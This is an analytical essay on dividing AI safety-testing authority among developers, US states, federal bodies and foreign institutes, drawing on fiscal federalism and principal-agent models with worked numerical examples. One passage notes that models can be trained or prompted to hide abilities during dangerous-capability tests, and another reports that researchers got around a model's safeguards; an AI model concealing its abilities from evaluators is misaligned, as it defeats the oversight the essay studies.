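# Who should control AI safety testing: developers, states or a central agency, and when control should move

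## What evaluation authority is and who holds it in December 2026

Evaluation authority is the power to set safety standards for an artificial intelligence (AI) model, design and run the tests, judge the results and act on them. Developers hold most of it in December 2026. The companies that build the most capable models test them for dangerous abilities before release. Government institutes test some of the same models, mostly with the company's permission, and a few private organisations do so under contract. Several American states and the European Union have written parts of this authority into law, while the US federal and British governments depend largely on agreements with the companies. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states moving ahead without one.

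### Models, tests and safety frameworks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what any current system can do. That definition is too loose for a statute, so lawmakers have mostly drawn the line by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, California and New York draw the line at 10²⁶ operations and cover only developers that had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. The EU puts its heaviest duties on models trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, and its AI Office can designate smaller models too. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, in May 2026, three models were above the American line and around fifteen were between the EU and American lines. These counts are rough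 because developers seldom publish their training compute, but the choice of line clearly changes how many companies have any duties.

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Some tests are lists of questions with known answers. In others, the model attempts a long task in a simulated network using software tools. In a human uplift study, testers give people a task and measure how much the model helps them.

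The score depends heavily on elicitation, which means drawing an ability out of the model through prompts, extra tools or further training. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin School memo, that good prompting can bring out abilities the developer did not expect, and that people can train or prompt a model to hide an ability during a test. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester did not try hard enough to find it.

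A safety framework is the developer's own written plan for severe risks. It lists the harms the company watches for, the level of capability at which each becomes unacceptable without extra protection, and the protections that then apply. These include security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. CSIS found that all nine sets of rules require developers to write a framework, publish it at least in redacted form, assess the model's risks, and mitigate them. The framework connects test results to decisions. Without one, a developer can learn that its model gives real help with a pathogen and have no prior commitment about what to do next.

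### The five functions

Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish developing an evaluation, conducting it and interpreting it. Anyone dividing public power over testing must also account for one step before the test and one after it, which makes five functions.

1. Setting the standard: the choice of which harms count, which models fall under the rules and how much capability is too much.
2. Designing the test: the work of turning a worry about, say, bioweapons into questions, tasks, a method of elicitation and a scoring rule.
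3. Running the test, which takes access to the model, computing power and skilled staff.
4. Judging the result. In a compliance check, the examiner looks at whether the developer followed its own published framework. In an adequacy check, the examiner looks at whether that framework is good enough.
5. Acting on the result: releasing the model, delaying it, adding safeguards, restricting its customers or withdrawing it.

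These roles overlap in practice. Thurnherr and colleagues describe test development as work that can include modelling the risk and writing the assessment criteria, so a test designer often sets part of the standard without formal power to do so. A judge may also need to know in detail how the designer built the test.

One office can also hold several functions. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the authority to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified measure of their cyber abilities. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets this standard and judges models against it, which leaves no qualified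 outsider able to catch a mistake. Liu would divide these roles, having federally funded research centres carry out the assessment and leaving the final decision with the security agencies.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a large American company uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and plans to sell it in the United States, Britain and the EU.

Evaluation starts with a standard, and the company writes most of it. State law requires the company to publish a framework, and the EU's AI Act requires it to evaluate the model and to assess and reduce its risks. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail, but the company still sets the capability thresholds. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, called CAISI until this autumn), contributes guidelines and helps industry write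 voluntary standards, under the mandate described in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*.

During training and in the weeks before release, the company's own staff design and run the bulk of the tests. This is developer-run evaluation. Other testers come in by invitation:

- CAISSI has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, by CSIS's account, and the June order adds a voluntary route by which a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
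- Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Cabinet Office, designs its own tests. It keeps the methods confidential to prevent manipulation, as techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, explained.
- An outside verifier, a private body that checks a developer's tests or safety practices, works on the developer's terms. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* notes that the big companies can limit such a firm's access and dispense with its evaluations.

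A model whose weights anyone can download is an exception, because an institute can test it without the developer's permission. In 2026, the AI Security Institute and CAISSI jointly assessed the cyber abilities of one such model, the Chinese-built Kimi K3, when it was already too late for anyone to delay its release.

The company's own managers compare its test results with the framework. The American and British institutes report their findings, which do not bind the company. State officials can enforce the statute against a developer that breaks it, and the European Commission can do the same under the AI Act. But the company can release the model without anyone outside it agreeing that the model is safe enough.

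The company then decides whether to add safeguards, limit the model to chosen customers or hold it back. The June order expressly creates no licence or preclearance requirement. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all omit that requirement. The European Commission has the strongest formal position of any public body here. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, but the provider doesn't need its approval before putting the model on sale.

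In the table, "binding" means the law backs the power or imposes the duty. "Voluntary" means that the power rests on consent, contract or a public promise, or that its results have no legal force.

| Function | Developer | Outside verifier | US state | US federal government | UK AI Security Institute | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Binding duty to have a framework; voluntary choice of thresholds | Absent | Binding on publishing a framework; absent on thresholds | Voluntary | Absent | Binding duties; voluntary Code of Practice |
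| Designing the test | Binding duty to evaluate in the EU; voluntary choice of method | Voluntary | Absent | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding, if it opens its own evaluation |
| Running the test | Binding duty in the EU; largely voluntary elsewhere | Voluntary; an approved Illinois bill adds a duty to use one | Absent | Voluntary, by agreement | Voluntary, by agreement | Binding, if it opens its own evaluation |
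| Judging the result | Binding duty to assess risk; voluntary choice of criteria | Voluntary | Binding, on breach of the statute only | Voluntary | Voluntary, as advice | Binding, on compliance with the AI Act |
| Acting on the result | Binding duty to mitigate; voluntary decision to release | Absent | Binding penalties for breach; absent on release | Absent under the testing scheme; binding under export controls | Absent | Binding on a model already on sale; absent on prior approval |

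Testing authority that depends on developers' consent can still produce a good deal of testing. Five leading developers have signed up with CAISSI, and the companies that signed a White House accord in September have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The weakness of this authority is that a developer that disagrees with a tester can end the arrangement.

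### Testing without the power to delay

Britain shows most clearly that a body can test models without having authority over their release. The AI Security Institute claims one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world and has tested several models before release. If it received the imagined model two weeks before launch and found that the safeguards against cyber misuse failed, it could tell the company and ministers, but it would have no power to change the launch date. techUK described the institute's evaluations as early warnings rather than verdicts of safe or unsafe, and said the institute is not a regulator.

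The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, criticised this gap in July. It said the testing body has first-rate technical capacity but relies on companies' cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access, set conditions for release and step in after harm. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). His position has some merit, since a developer may show more to a tester that cannot punish it. But this is an argument for separating the tester from the enforcer, and Britain currently has no enforcer for this purpose.

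On 12 June 2026, ten days after the president signed the order that disclaimed any licensing, the US government barred all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government used export controls, which are legally separate from the testing scheme. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The controls had ended by 1 July, when MLex (2026) carried a later statement from Anthropic saying that the directive followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

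A private company's researchers ran the test that led a government department to act. It is hard to tell what standard the department applied. Anthropic, an interested party, complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and no public document provides them. The US government can evidently halt a model already on the market, but it has no settled procedure for getting from a test to that decision.

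### Different tests suit different hands

Even a single function can have more than one holder. Thurnherr and colleagues, who consider only test design, first identify who is capable of developing a given test, then who among them is suitable. They consider four arrangements: a public institute works alone, an institute works with contracted experts, outside groups work independently on grants, or the AI company does the work itself.

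A tester's capability depends mainly on expertise, clearance to use secret information, access to the model and money. Some tests for chemical, biological or nuclear risks draw on classified data, which makes it difficult and sometimes impossible for private organizations to develop them at scale. The paper warns against exaggerating this limit, because a test of how well a model troubleshoots ordinary laboratory work needs no clearance. Access matters most where the tester has to adapt the method to one model over many rounds, or where the developer will publish the weights and a malicious user could retrain the model. Costs rise with the data and computing power needed and with specialists' pay.

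In the memo, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend different developers for different tests. One test checks whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon. Its testers need near-complete access to the model and may also need secret information, and the memo recommends that public institutes develop it in-house. For a human uplift study that uses only unclassified biology, Thurnherr and colleagues would fund several outside groups and perhaps also require the companies to build tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for a cyber test in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs, since cyber expertise exists inside and outside government and most of the information is open.

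American policy on cyber took the opposite approach when the June order put the benchmarking of advanced cyber abilities into a classified process under security agencies. The memo's reasoning may be out of date. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Mythos model, on restricted release since April, could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and a test built around unrepaired flaws is more sensitive than the kind Thurnherr and colleagues had in mind. Their classification of tests is informed judgement drawn from a workshop. They do not present it as a detailed algorithm, and they expect the answers to change as risks and methods do.

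Whether a body is suitable depends mostly on its incentives. The developer usually has the expertise and access, and can often do the work most cheaply, but it gains from a favourable result. An outside group that depends on contracts from AI companies has a milder conflict of interest. Under the memo's approach, a public body can let a conflicted party design a test if it could quickly detect a faulty one. If it could not, independence has to matter more than cost. This seems right, and it implies that a government needs some skill even for the functions it leaves to others.

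The memo gives three reasons against collecting all test design in one public institute: it is expensive, it does nothing to build up other testers, and a budget cut could then disable the whole system. According to Associated Press figures, CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Designing a test and running it also cost different amounts. The memo treats an uplift study as fairly cheap to develop, which is plausible for the protocol, but someone must then recruit and supervise participants, perhaps for weeks. A small institute might write such a study and have to pay another body to run it.

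The memo assigns one function, for one kind of test at a time, and barely covers when an assignment should change. Those who design the whole system have to decide which of the five functions should move, to whom, and on what trigger. The receiver could be an outside verifier, a state or a central body, meaning a public agency that holds one or more functions for a whole country or group of countries. A transfer trigger is the event, date, threshold or finding that moves a function from one holder to another. These choices can be made separately, and current proposals combine them differently. The Ada Lovelace Institute would add a regulator with power over release. A bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* would give the NSA mandatory access and make deployment generally depend on carrying out its recommendations. The order in which functions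 move also matters, because an agency that receives the power to act before it can test competently must rely on somebody else's finding, as the Commerce Department appears to have done in June.

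## Choosing the level of government: spillovers against local differences

In the United States, either the states or the federal government could take on any public function in AI testing. Economists study this kind of choice in fiscal federalism, the theory of which level of government should provide which public service. Their usual examples are parks, schools and roads, but the reasoning also applies to regulation. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, counted regulatory powers among the tasks a country must divide between its levels of government.

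### The decentralization theorem

The field's best-known result is the decentralization theorem, which the American economist Wallace Oates stated in his book *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). It applies when districts want different amounts of a public service, such as flood protection. If each district provides the amount that is best for its own residents, welfare is at least as high as when the central government provides the same amount everywhere, and usually higher. Ponce-Rodríguez, Hankla and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Political Economy of Decentralization*, quote Oates's two conditions: the service has no effects outside the district, and central provision saves no money.

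The proof is that a district can choose the uniform amount if that suits its residents, so letting it choose cannot make them worse off. If districts want different amounts, at least one will do better than it would under the uniform amount.

The theorem also assumes that local governments choose well for their residents and that the centre treats every district alike. Oates later defended the second assumption as realistic, arguing that a central agency rarely knows what people want in each place and that political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to give some areas more than others, even when that would be efficient.

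Many services have spillovers, which are benefits or harms that fall on people outside the jurisdiction making the decision. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, explain that a district that counts only its own benefits usually provides too little. The centre can take over the service or pay part of its cost through a matching grant, with a higher rate where more of the benefit leaves the district. Oates advised giving a service to the lowest level of government whose territory contains both its benefits and its costs.

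### The cost of central politics

The assumption that central policy is uniform is weak. A national government can build more flood defences on the coast than inland, and often does. If a well-meaning central government could tailor its policy to each district and account for spillovers, it would never do worse than the districts acting alone. Any case for local control would then have to rest on how central governments make decisions.

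*Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods* (Besley and Coate, 2003) models a legislature of locally elected representatives that spends money raised from everyone. Each district gains from spending at home but pays only part of the bill, so their interests conflict. If a narrow majority controls the legislature, it spends too much on its own districts and too little on the rest, and nobody knows in advance who will be in the majority. If the legislators cooperate, voters elect representatives who want more spending than the voters themselves do, and total spending is too high.

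Large spillovers reduce this conflict because people then care what happens in other districts. Besley and Coate therefore reach the same broad conclusion as Oates, but for a different reason. In Agrawal and colleagues' summary, local control is better when spillovers are weak and central control is better when they are strong. In Besley and Coate's model, local control can be better even when districts are identical, and central control may do badly despite strong spillovers if districts want very different things.

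Ponce-Rodríguez and colleagues argue that elected local governments take more account of outsiders when national party leaders control who stands for local office, since those leaders need votes across the country. They find support for this in education and health results from 135 countries over 30 years. Their argument gives little reason to expect the same of American states, where primary elections choose most candidates and national leaders have limited control over who runs.

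### An illustration with two states

This example uses invented numbers. States A and B each set a safety rule of strictness *x* for AI developers. Each state's rule gives the whole country a net benefit of *b·x* − *x*²/2, where *b·x* is the harm avoided, which rises in proportion to strictness, and *x*²/2 is the cost, which rises faster as the rule gets stricter. Each unit of strictness prevents less harm in A, where *b* is 8, than in B, where *b* is 12.

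The best rule for the country sets *x* equal to *b*, so A should have a rule of 8 and B a rule of 12. A rule that misses the best strictness by *d* causes a loss of *d*²/2. A uniform rule of 10 misses by 2 in both states, so the average loss is 2 per state.

If each state sets its own rule, it bears the whole cost and keeps a share *s* of the benefit. Its government maximises *s·b·x* − *x*²/2 and chooses *x* = *s·b*, which is too lax whenever *s* is below 1. The loss is 32(1 − *s*)² in A and 72(1 − *s*)² in B, or 52(1 − *s*)² on average.

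| Share of benefit falling outside the state | A's own rule | B's own rule | Average loss, separate rules | Average loss, uniform rule at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| 10% | 7.2 | 10.8 | 0.52 | 2 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 9.6 | 2.08 | 2 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 | 13 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 42.12 | 2 |

The uniform rule becomes better once about 20% of the benefit falls outside the state (the square root of 2/52, or 19.6%). This threshold depends on how much the states differ. With *b* at 5 and 15, a uniform rule of 10 is better only when more than about 45% of the benefit falls outside the state.

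The case for central control also depends on the centre choosing a sensible rule. Suppose, loosely following Besley and Coate, that one state's representatives control the national legislature and impose their favourite rule, 8 or 12, on both states. The average loss doubles to 4, and the turning point moves to about 28% of the benefit leaking out. If the centre picks a lax rule of 5, the average loss is 14.5 and the states do better until about 53% leaks out. If the centre forbids state rules and sets none of its own, strictness is zero and the average loss is 52, so the centre never does better than the states in this example.

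That last case matters for any bill that would preempt state AI laws. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study of past technologies, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that Congress has typically set a federal rule when it displaced state ones.

Larger spillovers don't always strengthen the case for central control. The working paper *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that when districts would spend more than the centre, a rise in spillovers can favour local control, because each district's residents gain more from their neighbours' higher spending. Likewise, if states were stricter on AI than Congress, people in lax states would gain from strict states' protections.

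### How well the theory fits AI

The market for frontier models is close to purely national. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to high development costs, the low cost of serving each additional customer, and products that are much the same everywhere. A developer that releases a model in Ohio generally releases it in Texas too, and someone in either state could use it to attack a computer network in a third state.

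Much of the benefit of a safety rule therefore goes to people outside the state that makes it. California has roughly 12% of the American population. If a Californian rule prevented a disaster that would have struck people evenly across the country, about 88% of the benefit would go to people elsewhere, far more than the 20% in the example. Residents also cannot protect themselves by moving to a stricter state, because it is exposed to the same models. This makes safety rules unlike the public services in the economist Charles Tiebout's model of local government, where people move to the place that offers the mix they want.

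Local differences look small by comparison. States may differ in their tolerance of risk, and a state that hosts AI companies has more jobs and tax revenue at stake. But Illinois has no obvious reason to want a much higher threshold than New York for AI help with a biological weapon. State laws are also similar so far, and California and New York use the same compute and revenue thresholds.

The costs of an AI rule also cross state borders, which the simple example leaves out. If a state bears only a share *c* of the cost, it chooses *x* = *s·b*/*c*, so its choice depends on the ratio of its benefit share to its cost share. A state with 12% of each would choose the right strictness, even though most of the effects fall elsewhere. A state with many developers bears a larger share of the cost than of the benefit and will tend to be too lax, while a state with none will tend to be too strict.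 With the original values of *b*, the uniform rule does better when the ratio is more than about 20% above or below 1. California's veto of S.B. 1047 fits the prediction for states with many developers, but a single veto is very weak evidence.

A large state can also set the rule for every state. If developers build one version of a model to meet the strictest law, B's rule of 12 applies in A as well. Even if no benefits spill over between states, the average loss is 4, twice the loss from a national compromise at 10. People in A also have no vote in the legislature that chose the rule.

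How often one state's rule would affect other states depends on the rule. A framework that a developer publishes under New York law is public in every state, and once the developer has run a test for one regulator, it has run it for all of them. A limit on who may use the model is easier to confine to one state. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, carmakers tolerated two emissions standards, California's and the national one, but resisted any more.

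Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that Congress should override a single outlier state when its rule is flawed and could realistically become the national standard. Their example is Vermont's 2014 law on labeling genetically modified food, which Congress overrode less than a month after it took effect in 2016. In September 2025, they judged that no state was close to setting AI policy for the country, and that conflicting rules on model development were plausible but had not yet appeared. California and New York have since enacted laws on frontier developers, so the claim that state activity is marginal is out of date. Because the two laws overlap, conflict is still more a risk than a current problem.

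Some people worry about the opposite, that states will compete for AI companies by weakening their rules. Evidence from other fields is mildly reassuring. Oates described a handful of studies of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration handed some environmental powers to the states. None found that pollution spending fell or that environmental quality got worse. The comparison with AI is loose, because residents can see and smell much of the pollution their state permits. Still, a law that applies to any model offered in the state gives a developer little reason to move its offices.

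### States as laboratories

Supporters of state regulation have another argument, which doesn't depend on local tastes. In 1932, Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could act as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Nobody yet knows which AI safety rules work, so it seems useful for several states to try different ones.

Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, question whether states experiment better than central governments, which can also run local trials. Britain, a highly centralised democracy, ran well over 100 pilot schemes in five years, according to a 2003 survey they cite. States have a reason to wait and copy, because the state that tries a new policy bears the whole risk of failure, while all the others can learn from the result. When several states experiment, they may all choose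 the option that looks most promising, whereas a central government can spread its trials across different options.

In Cai and Treisman's model of elections, local control usually leads to fewer experiments than would be best for the country, and central control often leads to too many. National politicians can win while losing some districts, so they can run risky trials in places whose votes they don't need. That is a poor way to choose test sites and a reason to set fixed criteria for any federal pilot.

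Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, consider which policies states try as well as how much they experiment. A state that wants to stop its neighbours from free-riding may pick a policy that suits them badly, which makes its results less useful to them. The prospect of later central control can correct this. If states expect the national government to adopt one policy for everyone, each has a reason to develop a successful policy that others could accept. Some states must then give up policies they prefer, but the benefits of the earlier competition may outweigh that loss. The similarity of the American frontier AI laws is consistent with this argument, but equally consistent with legislators copying each other's bills to save time.

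AI is poorly suited to these experiments because few models are above the American compute threshold and the same companies have to comply with every state's law, so each rule doesn't have its own separate group of developers. If Illinois makes a company hire an outside verifier and the company's safety improves, New Yorkers get the safer model too, and comparing the two states shows no difference.

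States would also learn slowly from rare disasters. Suppose two states could try their rules on entirely separate sets of models, which is a generous assumption, and that one rule leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and the other 0.5%. After ten years, there is about an 86% chance that neither state has had a catastrophe, in which case their results look identical even though one rule carries twice the annual risk. If a catastrophe does happen, Brandeis's condition is not met, because the damage is unlikely to stay in the state that ran the trial.

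States can still learn about things that happen often. They can find out what an audit costs, how many incident reports arrive, whether companies publish frameworks that a reader can check, and whether staff use protected channels to report problems. This information would be useful for a later federal law, which is a good reason to let states vary reporting and audit procedures for a few years. It is a much weaker reason to let them vary the level of catastrophic risk they accept.

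### Which level suits each function

Congress can divide evaluation authority between levels of government. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Janeba and Wilson (2011) in which the central government provides some public goods, local governments provide the rest, and the division between them is also a choice. The five functions differ enough in their spillovers and costs to justify a similar split.

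**Setting the standard** has the clearest case for a central body. The benefits are national, states have little reason to want different thresholds for severe harm, and one state's threshold may bind developers everywhere. The EU has already made this choice by setting the duties for general-purpose models once for all its member states. (Some of the benefit leaves the country or the Union too, which by Oates's rule points to a still higher level.)

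The central standard could be a minimum that states may exceed. *Tobin Meets Oates*, a study of people who care about equal access to public services, finds that a national minimum with local additions can outperform the other systems it analyses. In the two-state example, letting B exceed a minimum of 10 never does worse than a uniform 10, as long as B's extra strictness applies only in B. State additions therefore make most sense where a developer can comply in one state alone, such as by notifying that state's officials of an incident. Until a national standard exists, even imperfect state standards are better than none.

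**Designing tests** needs central money more than central control. Other testers can use a good test cheaply once it exists, so most of the benefit goes to people outside the state that paid for it. Matching grants can correct this. If 90% of a test's benefit falls outside the state, a grant for 90% of the cost leaves the state paying 10% of the cost for 10% of the benefit, which gives it the right incentive to build the test. Grants would not work well for standards, because their costs fall mainly on developers and their customers rather than on state budgets. With grants, several universities or state laboratories could try different test designs, and the centre could stop them from all building the same one. Federal agencies would keep control of tests that use classified data.

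Oates's condition about cost savings is not met for **running the tests**. A model has the same weights in Texas as in New York, so one competent test usually serves both. Fifty state offices, each funded at the federal testing centre's level of $10 million a year, would cost $500 million a year and repeat much of the same work. State officials also lack the local knowledge that usually favours local government, because the people who know most about a model work for its developer. A second test by a separate team is a valuable check on the first, but that team could come from an outside verifier or a foreign institute. States have a better claim to test how a model behaves in their own services, such as a benefits office.

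**Judging the results** can be split between the two levels of government. An adequacy check of a developer's framework requires technical skill and a view of how much risk is acceptable. If several states each made that judgement, the developer would have to satisfy the strictest, which would in effect set the national standard. A compliance check needs less technical skill, and a state attorney general's office could do much of it with documents and witnesses. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a precedent in food labelling, where Congress wrote national nutrition rules that states could enforce but not change.

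**Acting on the results** calls for central power over release but leaves room for state penalties. A state gets little protection from blocking a dangerous model only within its borders, because people elsewhere can still use the model to cause harm inside the state. If the developer responds by delaying the model nationwide, one state has decided for the whole country. Fines for breaking a reporting duty raise fewer problems, unless several states punish the same breach so heavily that they accidentally create a stricter national rule. State enforcement also protects against a central body that fails to act. This matters now because the federal testing scheme gives no agency the power to penalise a developer, while state laws do.

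## Deciding when an agency should replace the developer's judgement

Giving a central agency power over a model's release helps only if the agency makes better decisions than the developer. The developer knows more about its model than any agency does, but the agency's aims should be closer to the public's. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats this difference in information under uncertainty as the core challenge of AI regulation.

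Developer bias is the gap between the decision a developer prefers and the one that is best for the public. A developer can be biased without being dishonest. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) models a firm that suffers as much as everybody else if a technology proves harmful, but gains disproportionately if it proves beneficial. As an invented example, suppose releasing a model brings society a benefit of 1 if the model is safe and a harm of 9 if it is dangerous. Society should then allow the release if the chance of danger is below 10%. A developer that gains 2 instead of 1, and bears the full harm, would release the model if the chance were below about 18%. If it bore only half the harm, that threshold would rise to about 31%.

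Most of the theory on this trade-off is about companies, where a head office can decide on a project itself or leave the decision to a division manager who knows more but wants a bigger division. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a head office has the right to decide from the start, while a government has to take it from the developer. Bester (2005), in *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights*, gives control to the party with the most at stake, although the best choice also depends on how well the parties share information. The public has the most at stake in severe AI risks, so the main objection to moving control to an agency is that it lacks information.

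### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the model, a principal and an agent each try to find out how several possible projects would turn out, and more effort makes success more likely. If the principal succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent succeeds, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because a project she picked blindly could be much worse.

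In AI safety testing, the agency would be the principal and the developer the agent. Suppose the agency learns enough to judge for itself in 10% of cases and the developer does in 90%. The agency then makes its own choice 10% of the time and approves the developer's proposal 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). In the other 9%, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead. The developer therefore makes about eight in ten decisions, even though the agency has all the legal power.

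Overload and urgency both reduce an agency's real authority. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they wait for the finished document to get involved. An agency that first sees a model two weeks before launch is in much the same position. It would have more real authority if it began its own tests while the developer was still testing.

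Formal authority can still be useful to an agency that knows less than the developer. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the options would leave the principal (here, the agency) worse off than doing nothing, she can withhold approval until the agent (the developer) supplies information that rules that option out. This works only if the agency can verify the information. A developer could hand over test logs and let the agency rerun a sample of the tests, but a written assurance that the model is safe would not be enough. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted a similar division of work, with developers supplying the baseline risk models and outside evaluators challenging them with independent information. That information is hard to get without legal backing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that companies' terms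 of service often prohibit safety research, which exposes outside researchers to bans or legal action.

Taking authority away from the agent also has drawbacks. He has less reason to put effort into investigating if the principal may overrule him. If his aims are far from hers, he may also withhold information that would help her investigate. Similarly, a developer that expects an agency to overrule it might spend less on studying its model's risks and volunteer less of what it finds. Disclosure duties would reduce the withholding. The loss of effort is probably modest for AI companies, because they also study their models to improve them.

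How much effort is lost also depends on which function the agency takes over. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing and closer checking improves behaviour. A compliance check is monitoring of this kind, so an agency can take it over without discouraging research. Adequacy checks and the search for risks nobody has yet described have no such agreed standard, so taking them over could discourage research.

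Their model also gives a rough test for when the principal should keep authority. Suppose the agent's favourite option gives the principal, on average, 60% of the benefit of her own favourite. If she already has at least a 60% chance of knowing the best option, from experience or public information, she should keep the decision. Below 60%, the answer depends on how much harder the agent would work if he were in charge.

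### Relying on the developer's report

An agency could keep the final decision and ask the developer for advice. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), the economist Wouter Dessein compared this arrangement with letting the better-informed party decide. He found that delegating the decision is better unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the uncertainty of the party delegating it.

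Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works through the standard case. Suppose a release decision is a point on a scale, where higher numbers mean wider and earlier access. The best decision for the public, *x*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer knows *x*, while the agency knows only the range. The public's loss is the square of the distance between the actual decision and *x*, so doubling an error quadruples the loss. The developer always wants *x* + 0.2, which is a bias of 0.2.

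If the developer decides, it misses by 0.2 every time, so the loss is 0.2² = 0.04. If the agency decides with no information, its best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The third option is for the agency to decide based on the developer's report, though it cannot expect an exact one. If the agency believed every number it received, a developer that knew *x* was 0.3 would report 0.5. The agency would anticipate this and discount the report, so only a vague report is credible. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) uses work by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel to show that a report is credible only if a developer whose *x* lies on the boundary between two messages is indifferent between them.

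With a bias of 0.2, the developer can credibly say only whether *x* is below or above 0.1. The agency then chooses the midpoint of the reported range, 0.05 or 0.55. A developer at exactly *x* = 0.1 wants 0.3, which is 0.25 away from both. The agency's average loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or about 0.061. It does better with the report than without it, but worse than if it had let the developer decide.

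The table gives the average loss for several levels of bias. It also includes an arrangement that the economist Bengt Holmström proposed, in which the developer decides freely up to a cap.

| Developer bias | Developer decides | Developer decides under a cap | Agency decides on the report | Agency decides with no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
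| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Once the developer's bias reaches 0.25, its report carries no information. The agency still does better to leave the decision to the developer until the bias passes about 0.29. Above that level, the agency does better to decide for itself, even without the developer's information.

The cap does best throughout the table. With a bias of 0.2, the best cap is 0.8, which stops the developer from going too far when *x* is high and leaves it free otherwise. To set the cap, the agency has to know roughly how biased the developer is, but it doesn't have to judge each model. Of the five functions, the agency takes over part of setting the standard and doesn't change who does the testing.

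An agency that takes reports at face value does much worse. In one version of Ottaviani's model, the developer cannot tell whether the agency is sceptical or credulous. If the two are equally likely, the developer overstates *x* by 0.4, twice its bias. A sceptical agency subtracts 0.4 and learns the truth, but a credulous one follows the report and loses 0.16, four times what it would lose by openly letting the developer decide.

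Dessein's result also assumes that the expert already has the information. Deimen and Szalay (2017) find that asking the expert for advice works better than delegating the decision when the expert chooses what to learn. One explanation is that a developer without the final say can influence the decision only if its reports are believed, which gives it a reason to study questions that matter to the public. Developers choose which risks to investigate, so this finding seriously limits how far Dessein's result applies to AI.

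### When the agency's own tests are good enough

Suppose the agency now has tests of its own, and its estimate of *x* is right on average but has a random error with variance *v*. If the agency acts on this estimate, its average loss is *v*. The developer's loss is the square of its bias, *b*². Transferring control to the agency therefore reduces the average loss once *v* is below *b*².

For an agency to replace the developer's judgement, its typical error has to be smaller than the developer's bias. If the bias is 0.2, the variance of the agency's error must be below 0.04, which means a standard deviation below 0.2. If the bias is 0.1, the variance must be below 0.01. An agency that reduces its error by averaging independent tests would need four times as many tests to meet this lower limit.

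This rule leaves out a good deal:

- Developers make mistakes too. If the developer's own error has variance *w*, the agency only has to get below *b*² + *w*.
- An agency can be biased, perhaps towards caution, because people blame it for disasters more than for delays. The square of its bias counts against it.
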